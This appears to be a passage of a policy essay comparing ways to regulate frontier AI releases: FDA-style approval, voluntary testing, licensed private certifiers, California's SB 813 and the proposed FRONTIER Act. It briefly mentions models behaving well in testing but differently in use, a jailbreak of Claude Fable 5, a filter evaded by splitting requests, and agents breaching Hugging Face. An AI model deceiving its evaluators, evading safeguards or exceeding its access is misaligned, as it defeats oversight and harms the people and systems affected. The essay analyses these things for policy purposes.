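The **third stage** lasts as long as training, typically several months. The developer tests saved copies of the model and compares the results with its predictions. If the model is much more capable than expected, the developer has to revise its forecasts and may have to tighten security. In extreme cases, the board can halt training. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and on an experiment or argument to show that the model meets each one. Doing this during training is meant to save time afterwards.

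Aviation shows how exact such a list can be. An airliner's emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. New designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. *Certified Safe* recommends that requirements for AI be specific and testable, and that together they cover everything that matters, but it does not list them. It also warns that very specific requirements could miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety. Writing the list may well be harder than designing the rest of the process.

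In the **fourth stage**, the developer runs the agreed experiments and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones, and can add its own tests. If the model fails a requirement, such as one on hacking, the developer can offer more evidence, ask to release the model more narrowly, or change it, which means repeating many of the tests. Approval comes with a document that sets out the permitted uses, and any other deployment is illegal.

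The **fifth stage** lasts as long as the model is in use. The developer and the agency retest the model with the latest techniques for drawing out its abilities, since new software built around a model can make it more capable. The developer does not have to renew its approval at fixed intervals.

Congress has not enacted anything like this since 2024. Even the pending American AI Security Act would require only a short review before release, and the developer could release without waiting for it if the government missed its deadline.

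### Does a frontier model fit the conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell ask what conditions approval regulation needs to work, and whether frontier AI meets them. They take no position on whether approval regulation is the best policy, even for drugs.

**The agency needs a definable product.** A drug is the same molecule in the pharmacy as in the trial, but a developer or customer can retrain part of an AI model or connect it to software that gives it new abilities. The regulator then has to decide whether the result is a new product that needs its own approval. The company that adapts a model may also not be the one that built it, and may lack the information needed to test it properly.

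The computing threshold has a similar problem. *Certified Safe* notes that one of the best models of 2021, with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), scored lower on a widely used test than a model from late 2023 with 7 billion. A threshold that catches the dangerous models today could miss equally capable ones a few years later. Executive Order 14409 avoids this by testing for ability instead of counting operations, but developers then cannot be sure whether the rule applies until they have a model to test.

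**Someone must be able to measure the risk.** This is the condition frontier AI is furthest from meeting. Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver, and a trial with enough patients gives a reasonable estimate of how often a new drug will do so. Nobody can estimate in this way how often a model will contribute to a catastrophe, because there is no series of past catastrophes to count. People who test models by attacking them mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of American mortgage institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cite work suggesting that an advanced model might behave well in testing but differently in use.

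An agency could avoid some of this by asking whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing, without estimating how often people will use it that way. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach to hacking. But it sets no equivalent threshold for biology, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing viruses could fall outside the order. Knowing that a model can find software flaws also does not settle whether the public would be safer without it, since defenders need to find the same flaws.

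**The regulator must be able to see what the firm does.** Drug companies register the products they are studying, and hospitals, funders and outside scientists know about the trials. Even so, firms do not always keep their promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. They also report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI developers have had nothing like that supervision, and they have kept inconsistent and incomplete records of their own tests.

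**The ban has to be enforceable.** Frontier AI does somewhat better on this condition. Training a leading model takes so much computing that the data centre's operator, and perhaps the government, can notice it. The few large companies that train such models are also easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones would be. But cheaper training would weaken both advantages, and a developer could still use an unapproved model internally or deploy a different version from the one the agency approved. A national regulator also cannot control what laboratories abroad develop.

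Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not yet exist but could develop, as they did for drugs. From 1906 the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but it gained the power to review new ones in advance only in the 1930s, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulation might develop in a similar way, starting with reporting and voluntary testing and adding a veto once the tests are good enough. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harm might come before then and be hard to recover from. Supporters of early approval rely on that possibility, which is a serious argument for preparing an agency now, but the agency would still need adequate tests.

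### Voluntary testing and the White House

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models that developers choose to submit before release. Sexton describes most laboratories as responsible and cooperative, but objects that any of them can stop taking part. He puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too little to assess models systematically, and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year. CAISI would need the money whether it reviewed the models itself or supported private verifiers.

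In spring 2026 the White House seemed to be moving towards stricter rules for AI releases. Concern had grown about models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit flaws in software. Castro recounts in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, later said the administration wanted to support innovation and was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

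The order that followed in June made testing voluntary. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. One of the few changes shortened the government's early access to models, which mattered a good deal to developers. According to the advisory firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30.

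By autumn the administration was relying more on the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the September accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards what the president called "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor's findings could embarrass a company into delaying a model, but the accord gave the government no power to refuse a release.

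### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government had already shown that it could stop a model without an approval law. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the order, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter relied on export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

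The directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company was defending its own product, and the administration did not publish an account that would let anyone check Anthropic's.

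Sexton writes that another company had found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but met a very different response, and he asks whether a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War had influenced the decision. He does not show that it had, but without a published reason, Anthropic's customers could not rule it out.

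The government later lifted the restrictions. The libertarian Cato Institute reports that Fable returned after several weeks, following private talks between Anthropic and the White House, with new safeguards that limited what it could do and switched users to weaker models more often. According to Sexton, the administration did not say what had changed to make the model safe.

This episode supports the case for a statute more than the case for requiring approval before release. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The problem that worried the government emerged afterwards, and a regulator might well have approved the model on the same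 evidence.

An agency would also have needed to decide in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify refusing a release. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it expected someone to find a universal one eventually. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to block a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Under a more lenient rule, the agency would have to say how much help to a hacker is acceptable. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

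### Objections to the gate

Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, rejects the comparison with medicines. He argues that a drug acts physically on the body, while a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing. American law generally punishes fraud or defamation after publication rather than requiring authors to get permission first. His objection has some merit, especially if officials could refuse a model because they disliked its answers about politics. But some AI systems now carry out tasks on other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they breached Hugging Face, and that is hard to describe as publishing. Punishment afterwards also does little good if the developer cannot pay for the damage. A statute could meet part of Castro's objection by limiting the review to a short list of dangerous capabilities, as the American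 AI Security Act would.

He also expects review to slow development, since developers work on a timescale of months and the FAA can take five to nine years to approve a new aircraft. Sexton concedes that agencies can be slow. To save time, *Certified Safe* proposes planning the tests during training, and the American AI Security Act sets a deadline. Neither has been tried on a frontier model, and a short deadline helps only if the agency has enough staff to meet it.

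Foreign competition is a more difficult problem for supporters. If a laboratory abroad publishes a model's weights, Americans can download them whatever an American regulator decides. Sexton would apply his rule to any laboratory releasing a frontier model in the United States, but that would not stop the downloads. Carpenter and Ezell agree that approval in one country would have limited effect without common minimum rules and international monitoring. As an encouraging precedent, they point to Europe, which began with weaker drug regulation than the US and later moved towards the American standard. Models are harder to control than drugs, though, because they can be copied in an afternoon without being shipped across a border.

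How much this matters depends on how far ahead American developers are. If foreign models are a year behind, delaying a dangerous American one by two months could give hospitals and banks time to repair their software. The delay achieves little if equally good foreign models are freely available, and the American company loses customers. Castro would rather put the effort into repairing insecure systems, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI. Those repairs would be worth making under any regime, and letting defenders use a model first would help. His alternative is weaker for biological risks, because there is no comparable repair for a population exposed to a new virus.

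Castro and the Cato Institute both fear that politicians would use the power to approve models to reward friends and punish opponents. Sexton shares this concern about placing the decision in the executive branch, but he argues that the White House already has a standing veto in practice and that a statute would at least require it to apply the same rules to everyone. The Cato Institute reads the Fable episode similarly, calling the present arrangement a licensing system in disguise. It considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and unsuitable for AI, but thinks the informal process is worse in some respects. A formal regulator would have to give public reasons tied to specific risks and allow companies to challenge them.

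The Cato Institute therefore also asks Congress for a statutory regime, limited to significant risks and overseen by the other branches of government. It disagrees with Sexton about how to treat a model that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous or safe. Sexton would keep it off the market until it passes a review, while the Cato Institute wants industry to lead development and regulators to have narrow powers. Because the available tests can establish so little, this disagreement could affect many models, and an agency with CAISI's present budget would struggle to determine which are dangerous and which are safe.

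## The case for licensed certifiers in place of a regulator

If a government agency lacks the staff and tests to judge a frontier model, the government could license private firms to do most of the regulating. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield first circulated this idea in December 2019. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) calls the arrangement a "regulatory market". The government would set the goals of regulation, and competing private regulators would work out how to meet them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators.

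These private regulators would have a bigger job than a Guernsey fund administrator, who applies tests the GFSC has written. They would write their own requirements, monitor the companies that hired them and, if government authorised it, fine those that broke the rules.

### How a regulatory market would work

Clark and Hadfield use self-driving cars as one example. Government first sets an outcome, either a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. They want government to choose the outcome because that choice settles how much risk the public should bear, and voters can hold a government to account for it.

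Firms then apply for licences to regulate car companies. Each applicant has to show that its method would achieve the outcome. One applicant might collect data from every car on the road and use machine learning to identify driving likely to cause accidents. The government licenses several applicants so that car companies can choose between them.

Each car company must sign a contract with one of the licensed regulators. It can compare them on price and efficiency and switch between them, but it can't opt out. The government supervises the regulators. It might count the accidents involving each regulator's clients, and suspend, restrict or revoke a regulator's licence if its clients' cars crash too often.

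Hadfield and Clark have since applied the model to frontier AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Clark now works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a scheme would regulate. Their example is the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. Government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have hired a licensed red-teaming firm, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would decide which firms deserve a licence. At first they would apply the general principle that a firm's work should justify high confidence that a model won't help terrorists produce certain toxins, even under the best available attacks. They would decide what counts as "high confidence" and could add more specific requirements as they learned.

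Government would find it much harder to supervise private regulators on catastrophic risk than on accident rates, because it can't compare them by counting catastrophes. A red-teaming firm whose clients have caused no attack in five years may be very good or may have been lucky. Experts would therefore have to judge the firm's methods, although the scheme was meant to leave methods to the market.

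### Why competition might improve the rules

Clark and Hadfield's main argument is that requiring every AI developer to buy regulation would give investors a reason to pay for new tests and monitoring tools. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's budget was about $6 billion. Companies were spending heavily to make AI more capable, but hardly anyone could profit from finding better ways to regulate it.

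The people best able to build those tools mostly work for the developers. Clark and Hadfield imagine OpenAI's safety team leaving to form a start-up. Once the start-up had proved to government that its methods worked, it could sell them to the whole industry. They also expect companies to share data more readily with a private firm, which a contract can bind to secrecy, than with a government that might use it for other purposes.

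On their account, a regulatory market should also be easier to supervise, because government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Rival regulators would also have a reason to expose one another's cheating. These are good arguments for AI in hiring or banking, where thousands of firms use it. They are weaker for frontier models, because only a handful of companies train them and an agency could watch those companies directly.

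A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Japan and Canada could require different outcomes and still license the same regulator, which would spare a developer from dealing with two separate systems. The governments wouldn't have to agree on common rules first.

Something like this already exists for medical devices. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer pays an authorised private auditor for one audit, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US accept the result. Officials supervise the auditors partly by accompanying them on inspections. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that manufacturers liked having one audit instead of five, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say how well the program worked. Governments set the requirements that the auditors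 check, so the auditors compete to do audits, not to write better rules.

Legal services in England and Wales come closer to the full model. A 2007 law set up a Legal Services Board, which approves and oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers, and those bodies write the rules. When Clark and Hadfield wrote, there were nine such bodies, but some had grown out of professional associations that used to regulate their own members, so the law did not create a market made up only of new regulators.

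### Whether rivals would compete on leniency

Clark and Hadfield intend private regulators to compete on cost, not quality. To get the licence it needs to operate, a regulator must show that it achieves the outcome government has set. The cheapest licensed regulator should therefore be as safe as the most expensive.

The obvious objection is that a developer will hire whichever certifier gives it the least trouble. For a frontier developer, the fee would probably matter much less than the income it loses if a certifier holds up a release for two months. A certifier can shorten that delay by inventing a faster test or by leaving out a test that models tend to fail. The developer gains either way, and only someone who can measure the quality of the certifier's work can tell which of the two it did.

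The authors accept that this could happen, writing that without strong oversight, private regulators "may only 'compete' by lowering their standards". They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. They argue that government must monitor results and be ready to suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that skimps on its work to win clients. A regulator that loses its licence loses all its business, which should outweigh the gain from pleasing one developer.

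This threat works only if government notices when a regulator has become lax. It can do so when the failures are car accidents, but with frontier models it would need its own experts to repeat some of the tests. Hadfield and Clark concede that government would still have to recruit technical staff and adequately fund its oversight, although it might need less money than if it regulated developers itself. An agency as small as CAISI would therefore still need more staff and money to oversee a private market.

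Clients must also have other regulators to go to. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI, because each private regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Frontier AI is close to that. If six developers shared two regulators and government revoked one licence, about half the industry would need a new regulator at once, and the only one left would have a monopoly. Officials might well prefer to issue a warning. Similarly, so many financial rules depended on the rating agencies' ratings that a threat to withdraw the agencies' official status was hard to believe.

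Finally, government has to want to use the power. Hadfield and Clark say their model can't make up for a lack of political will to regulate the technology industry. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of regulatory markets, assumes more favourable conditions, with a single government that sets the incentives for private regulators and is strong enough to make every AI company use one before deploying an advanced system. Its subtitle says that "Vigilant Incentives" help such markets improve safety. This is a reasonable claim about a market backed by a strong government, but no American government has yet required frontier developers to use a private regulator before deployment.

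The power to withdraw licences is therefore a good answer to the objection when bad regulation causes visible harm within a year or two. It is a weaker answer for rare catastrophes, because a lax regulator could keep its licence for years before anything went wrong.

### Private governance

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, proposes a voluntary version of licensed certification. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central regulator mainly because interest groups could lobby it. Ball worries less about technology companies than about groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. They could press a single agency to make AI less useful, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review AI output. He thinks legislatures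 should settle such conflicts in the open.

Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, still lacks money and modern computer systems despite having had support from both parties. Ball accepts that government can hire experts, as the British and American AI safety institutes had done, but he expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster and thinks philanthropists would fund them.

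The essay *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a proposal in which a government commission would license private bodies that have technical credibility and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards. A developer that wants a certificate would choose a body, meet its standards and undergo an audit about once a year. In return, the certificate would protect the developer from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

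A certifier can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks the standards, and the protection does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. If the commission finds that a certifier has been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations, it can revoke that certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier covers then loses its protection.

Unlike Clark and Hadfield's version, this gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier with a reputation for being lax. It also makes a licence harder to revoke, because doing so would punish careful clients along with careless ones. *Liability for Misuse of Models* objects that a certifier risks only its future income, and suggests requiring it to put up its own capital as well.

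Asked for an existing example, Ball pointed to the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. A company can list there only if it has hired a "nominated adviser", one of several private firms that compete for this work. The adviser confirms that the company meets the admission rules, continues to oversee it and reports breaches to the exchange. This role is close to that of a Guernsey administrator. Unlike the exchange's rules, Ball's scheme would let a developer release its models without being certified.

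Ball would also certify the company instead of each model, because models go out of date quickly. A developer that passed its audit in January could release a new model in June that no outsider had examined, unless the certifier's standards required a separate test.

### What the developer gains and the injured person loses

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital spends $40 million on repairs. It can sue the criminal, but the police may never find him, and he is unlikely to have $40 million. The hospital might then sue the model's developer, perhaps because the model's safeguards were too easy to get round. It would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. It might lose, but the possibility of a large award gives the developer a reason to build better safeguards.

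Under Ball's proposal, the hospital's claim against a certified developer would fail unless the hospital could prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. The developer would be protected from claims it couldn't easily predict, but the hospital, which never agreed to this exchange, would lose its only realistic source of compensation.

Ball compares the developer to a telephone company, which fraud victims can't sue just because a swindler used its lines. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary uses of a general tool, but a developer can, at least to some extent, train a model to refuse to help with fraud, which a telephone company can't do with its network. Ball himself argues elsewhere in the paper that acting on the developer can be more effective than pursuing every criminal, because the police could not keep up if a model helped commit 10,000 frauds in a day. He wants certification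 to replace the pressure of lawsuits, so the value of his bargain depends on the quality of the standards.

The protection also doesn't cover harm from a company's own use of its models, so it probably wouldn't apply to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Ball suggests that legislators could also limit it to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. The hospital would still have no claim, but victims of a catastrophe might. *Liability for Misuse of Models* proposes a compulsory and lower limit, so that developers always have something to lose.

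Legislators can also offer weaker protection. They could have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, while letting the injured person present evidence to the contrary. Or they could have courts treat the certificate as one piece of evidence among many. California's SB 813 originally included the presumption but was later changed to treat certification as evidence.

| Arrangement | Effect in the hospital's lawsuit | What the hospital would have to do |
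|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | The certificate defeats an ordinary claim over customer misuse | Prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| SB 813, earlier version | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care | Produce enough evidence to overcome the presumption |
| SB 813, as signed | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Prove its case in the usual way and answer the audit if the developer relies on it |

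A presumption may sound harsher than it is. The hospital would normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption's effect would depend on how much evidence judges required to overcome it.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation for the states. The plan offered companies voluntary certification and some legal immunity if they met the standards. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom considered federal AI legislation unrealistic in 2025, and by that October it was looking for more state lawmakers to introduce its plan. Fathom says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that it is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from corporations.

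SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with Fathom's backing, was the main attempt to enact it. The law firm Pillsbury called the early bill a "certification shield". Under the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" for renewable three-year terms. To qualify, an organisation would need a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. It would then certify AI models and applications, and withdraw the certificate from any that no longer met its requirements. If someone sued over an injury or damaged property, the court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

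Legislators later removed the presumption and the Attorney General's role. A new state commission would instead designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organisations. By June 2026 the commission was also to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with California law and a more demanding one for developers that wanted to show they had gone further.

Business groups objected to this version too. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce as saying that no seven commissioners could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet, a trade association, argued that California would add to a patchwork of conflicting state standards.

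The committee also explained why California had no compulsory AI audits, although legislators had repeatedly proposed them. An early draft of the state's frontier transparency law would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year, but the final law dropped this requirement. In a letter about another bill, business groups had described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and no rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and by what standards. This helps explain why the final SB 813 regulates auditors more than AI models.

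The committee's amendments added the clause about evidence in court. The legislature then dropped the commission and both sets of standards, and gave the work to the existing Government Operations Agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 became Chapter 179 of California's 2026 statutes, without the proposed protection from lawsuits. Some commentary still says that the bill failed. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, for instance, describes it as a shield from lawsuits and reports that it died in the 2026 session.

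### What the signed law does

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an IVO and lose that status. An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the tests and methods it proposes to use. This keeps a little of Clark and Hadfield's idea, because each IVO can use its own methods. But the agency designates the auditor for its expertise, and the law requires neither the agency nor the auditor to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

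The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff and independence. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses only if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards, and the agency must report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

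Under the law's express terms, no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating an AI system. The agency must also state on its website that publishing its criteria is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system. A developer that advertised its model as "approved by California" would be wrong, even if it had passed an IVO's assessment.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause doesn't say that the developer must have passed the audit, so the plaintiff could try to use a critical audit against the developer, just as the developer could use a favourable one in its defence. No one can be held liable solely for failing to meet one of these standards. The clause will have little effect until the agency's process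 produces standards to audit against.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the agency's deadline, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The press release calls the law the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation and describes the framework as voluntary.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive she saw the framework as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called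 California's laws a step in the right direction.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut kept more of the original bargain. Its legislature passed a pilot programme for IVOs in spring 2026, months before California acted, although McNerney's office claims the first such law for California. Fathom describes the pilot as a voluntary framework in which IVOs assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. (Its announcement calls the bill HB 5222, while TechNet's letter to the California committee places the pilot in SB 5.)

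The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. An essay in AI Frontiers reports that their certificates would help companies in court but not shield them completely from liability. The essay objects to developers choosing and paying their certifiers, and favors compulsory liability insurance instead. A pilot with five IVOs could at least show whether any firms want the work and whether developers will pay for a certificate that offers only partial protection.

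Other states have gone less far. Virginia has told a state commission to study the approach, and legislators in Ohio and Minnesota have proposed IVO bills of their own. The Minnesota bill would create a licence for IVOs.

No law enacted by December 2026 lets a certificate replace a regulator's approval of a frontier model, and no American law requires that approval. Clark and Hadfield's compulsory system would come closest to making a certificate a condition of release, but no state has adopted such a condition. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but developers won't have to wait for one before releasing a model. In California and Connecticut, developers don't have to use an independent verification organization (IVO), and those that do can still release a model immediately after a bad report.

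## The case for certifiers backed by a government power to stop a model

A certifier's unfavourable report would have more effect if it went to an agency that could stop the model. Some legislators therefore favour a middle position between pre-approval and private certification. Private bodies would examine developers, who would still decide when to release their models, but the government could halt a model that seemed about to cause a catastrophe. The agency would not have to review every release, so it could be smaller than an FDA for AI. It could also act on problems discovered only after release, such as the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

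The most detailed plan of this kind is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The L.A. Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls it the strongest and most comprehensive federal AI regulation yet, but doubts that it will entirely please either safety advocates or large technology companies.

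### Three tiers of developer

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets tiers of duties for developers based on how much computing they use, how much they earn and how much they spend. Developers in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
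| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

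To move up a tier, a developer must meet the thresholds for both money spent on AI and money earned over the previous 36 months. A laboratory that had spent $9 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, however capable its model was.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if smaller models became dangerous.

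In the yearly compliance audit, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially followed its own framework, describes any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Auditors need technical expertise but no government licence. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could not pass by writing itself very lax rules.

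The IVO has to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, which Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review. The IVO examines the framework, the company's governance, its monitoring of risks and its safeguards. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines rather vaguely as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer must give the IVO timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.

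An IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it. Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so a developer cannot receive a critical report and keep it from the government. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether someone else can reproduce an IVO's findings. These assessments resemble the GFSC's back-checks on fund administrators in Guernsey, and neither regulator has to carry out a set number of them.

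Unlike Dean Ball's proposal, the FRONTIER Act gives developers no protection from lawsuits. It makes IVOs almost entirely immune from claims over a catastrophe.

### From a bad finding to an emergency order

Suppose a very large developer sells a model with a filter meant to block requests for help with dangerous viruses. The developer's IVO finds that the filter often fails when a user splits a request into several innocent-looking questions. The IVO delivers its report on 1 March.

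The developer has 14 days, until 15 March, to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do. It promises a better filter by the end of June. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. On 22 March it answers that the plan is inadequate, because the model would stay on sale for three months with a filter that doesn't work. By 31 March, 30 days after receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

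So far nobody has ordered the developer to fix the filter. The developer would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day for missing one of these deadlines or misrepresenting the facts to the Under Secretary, but the bill contains no general duty to carry out an IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". The bill does not explain that phrase further, and a determined official might use it to create such a duty.

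On 10 April the IVO's testers get the model to write working instructions that are not publicly available, and find signs that a customer has been asking for the same thing. The IVO decides that the model now poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, so by 13 April.

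The Secretary may then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model, based on only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The Secretary should normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step in an emergency by explaining why in writing. The order takes effect the day the Secretary serves it, also covers modified versions of the model, and lasts at most 45 days. During that time, no court can review it unless the developer claims that the law is unconstitutional.

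The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary conducts. There, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer applies on the last day, 24 April, the Secretary must decide by 24 May, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A developer that is confident of winning should apply sooner. If it applied on 14 April, the decision would be due by 14 May, and the provisional order would lapse a week after the decision.

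A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the reasons. If the Secretary issues it on 25 May, it runs for 90 days, until 23 August. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift the order early if the developer meets the conditions stated in it. Once the order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Judges applying that test usually give the agency some benefit of the doubt. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation can lead to ten years in prison.

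In this example, 44 days passed between the IVO's first report and the order, mainly because the first finding was not serious enough to justify an order. In a sudden emergency, the Secretary could act on the day of the referral. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and can stop a model from a developer in any tier, including one that has no IVO.

### Release without a gate

None of these steps has to happen before a release. The bill requires developers to publish a transparency report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. The developer writes the report, and no official has to read it before customers start using the model. The report describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of the developer's tests for catastrophic risk, and how far outsiders took part in those tests.

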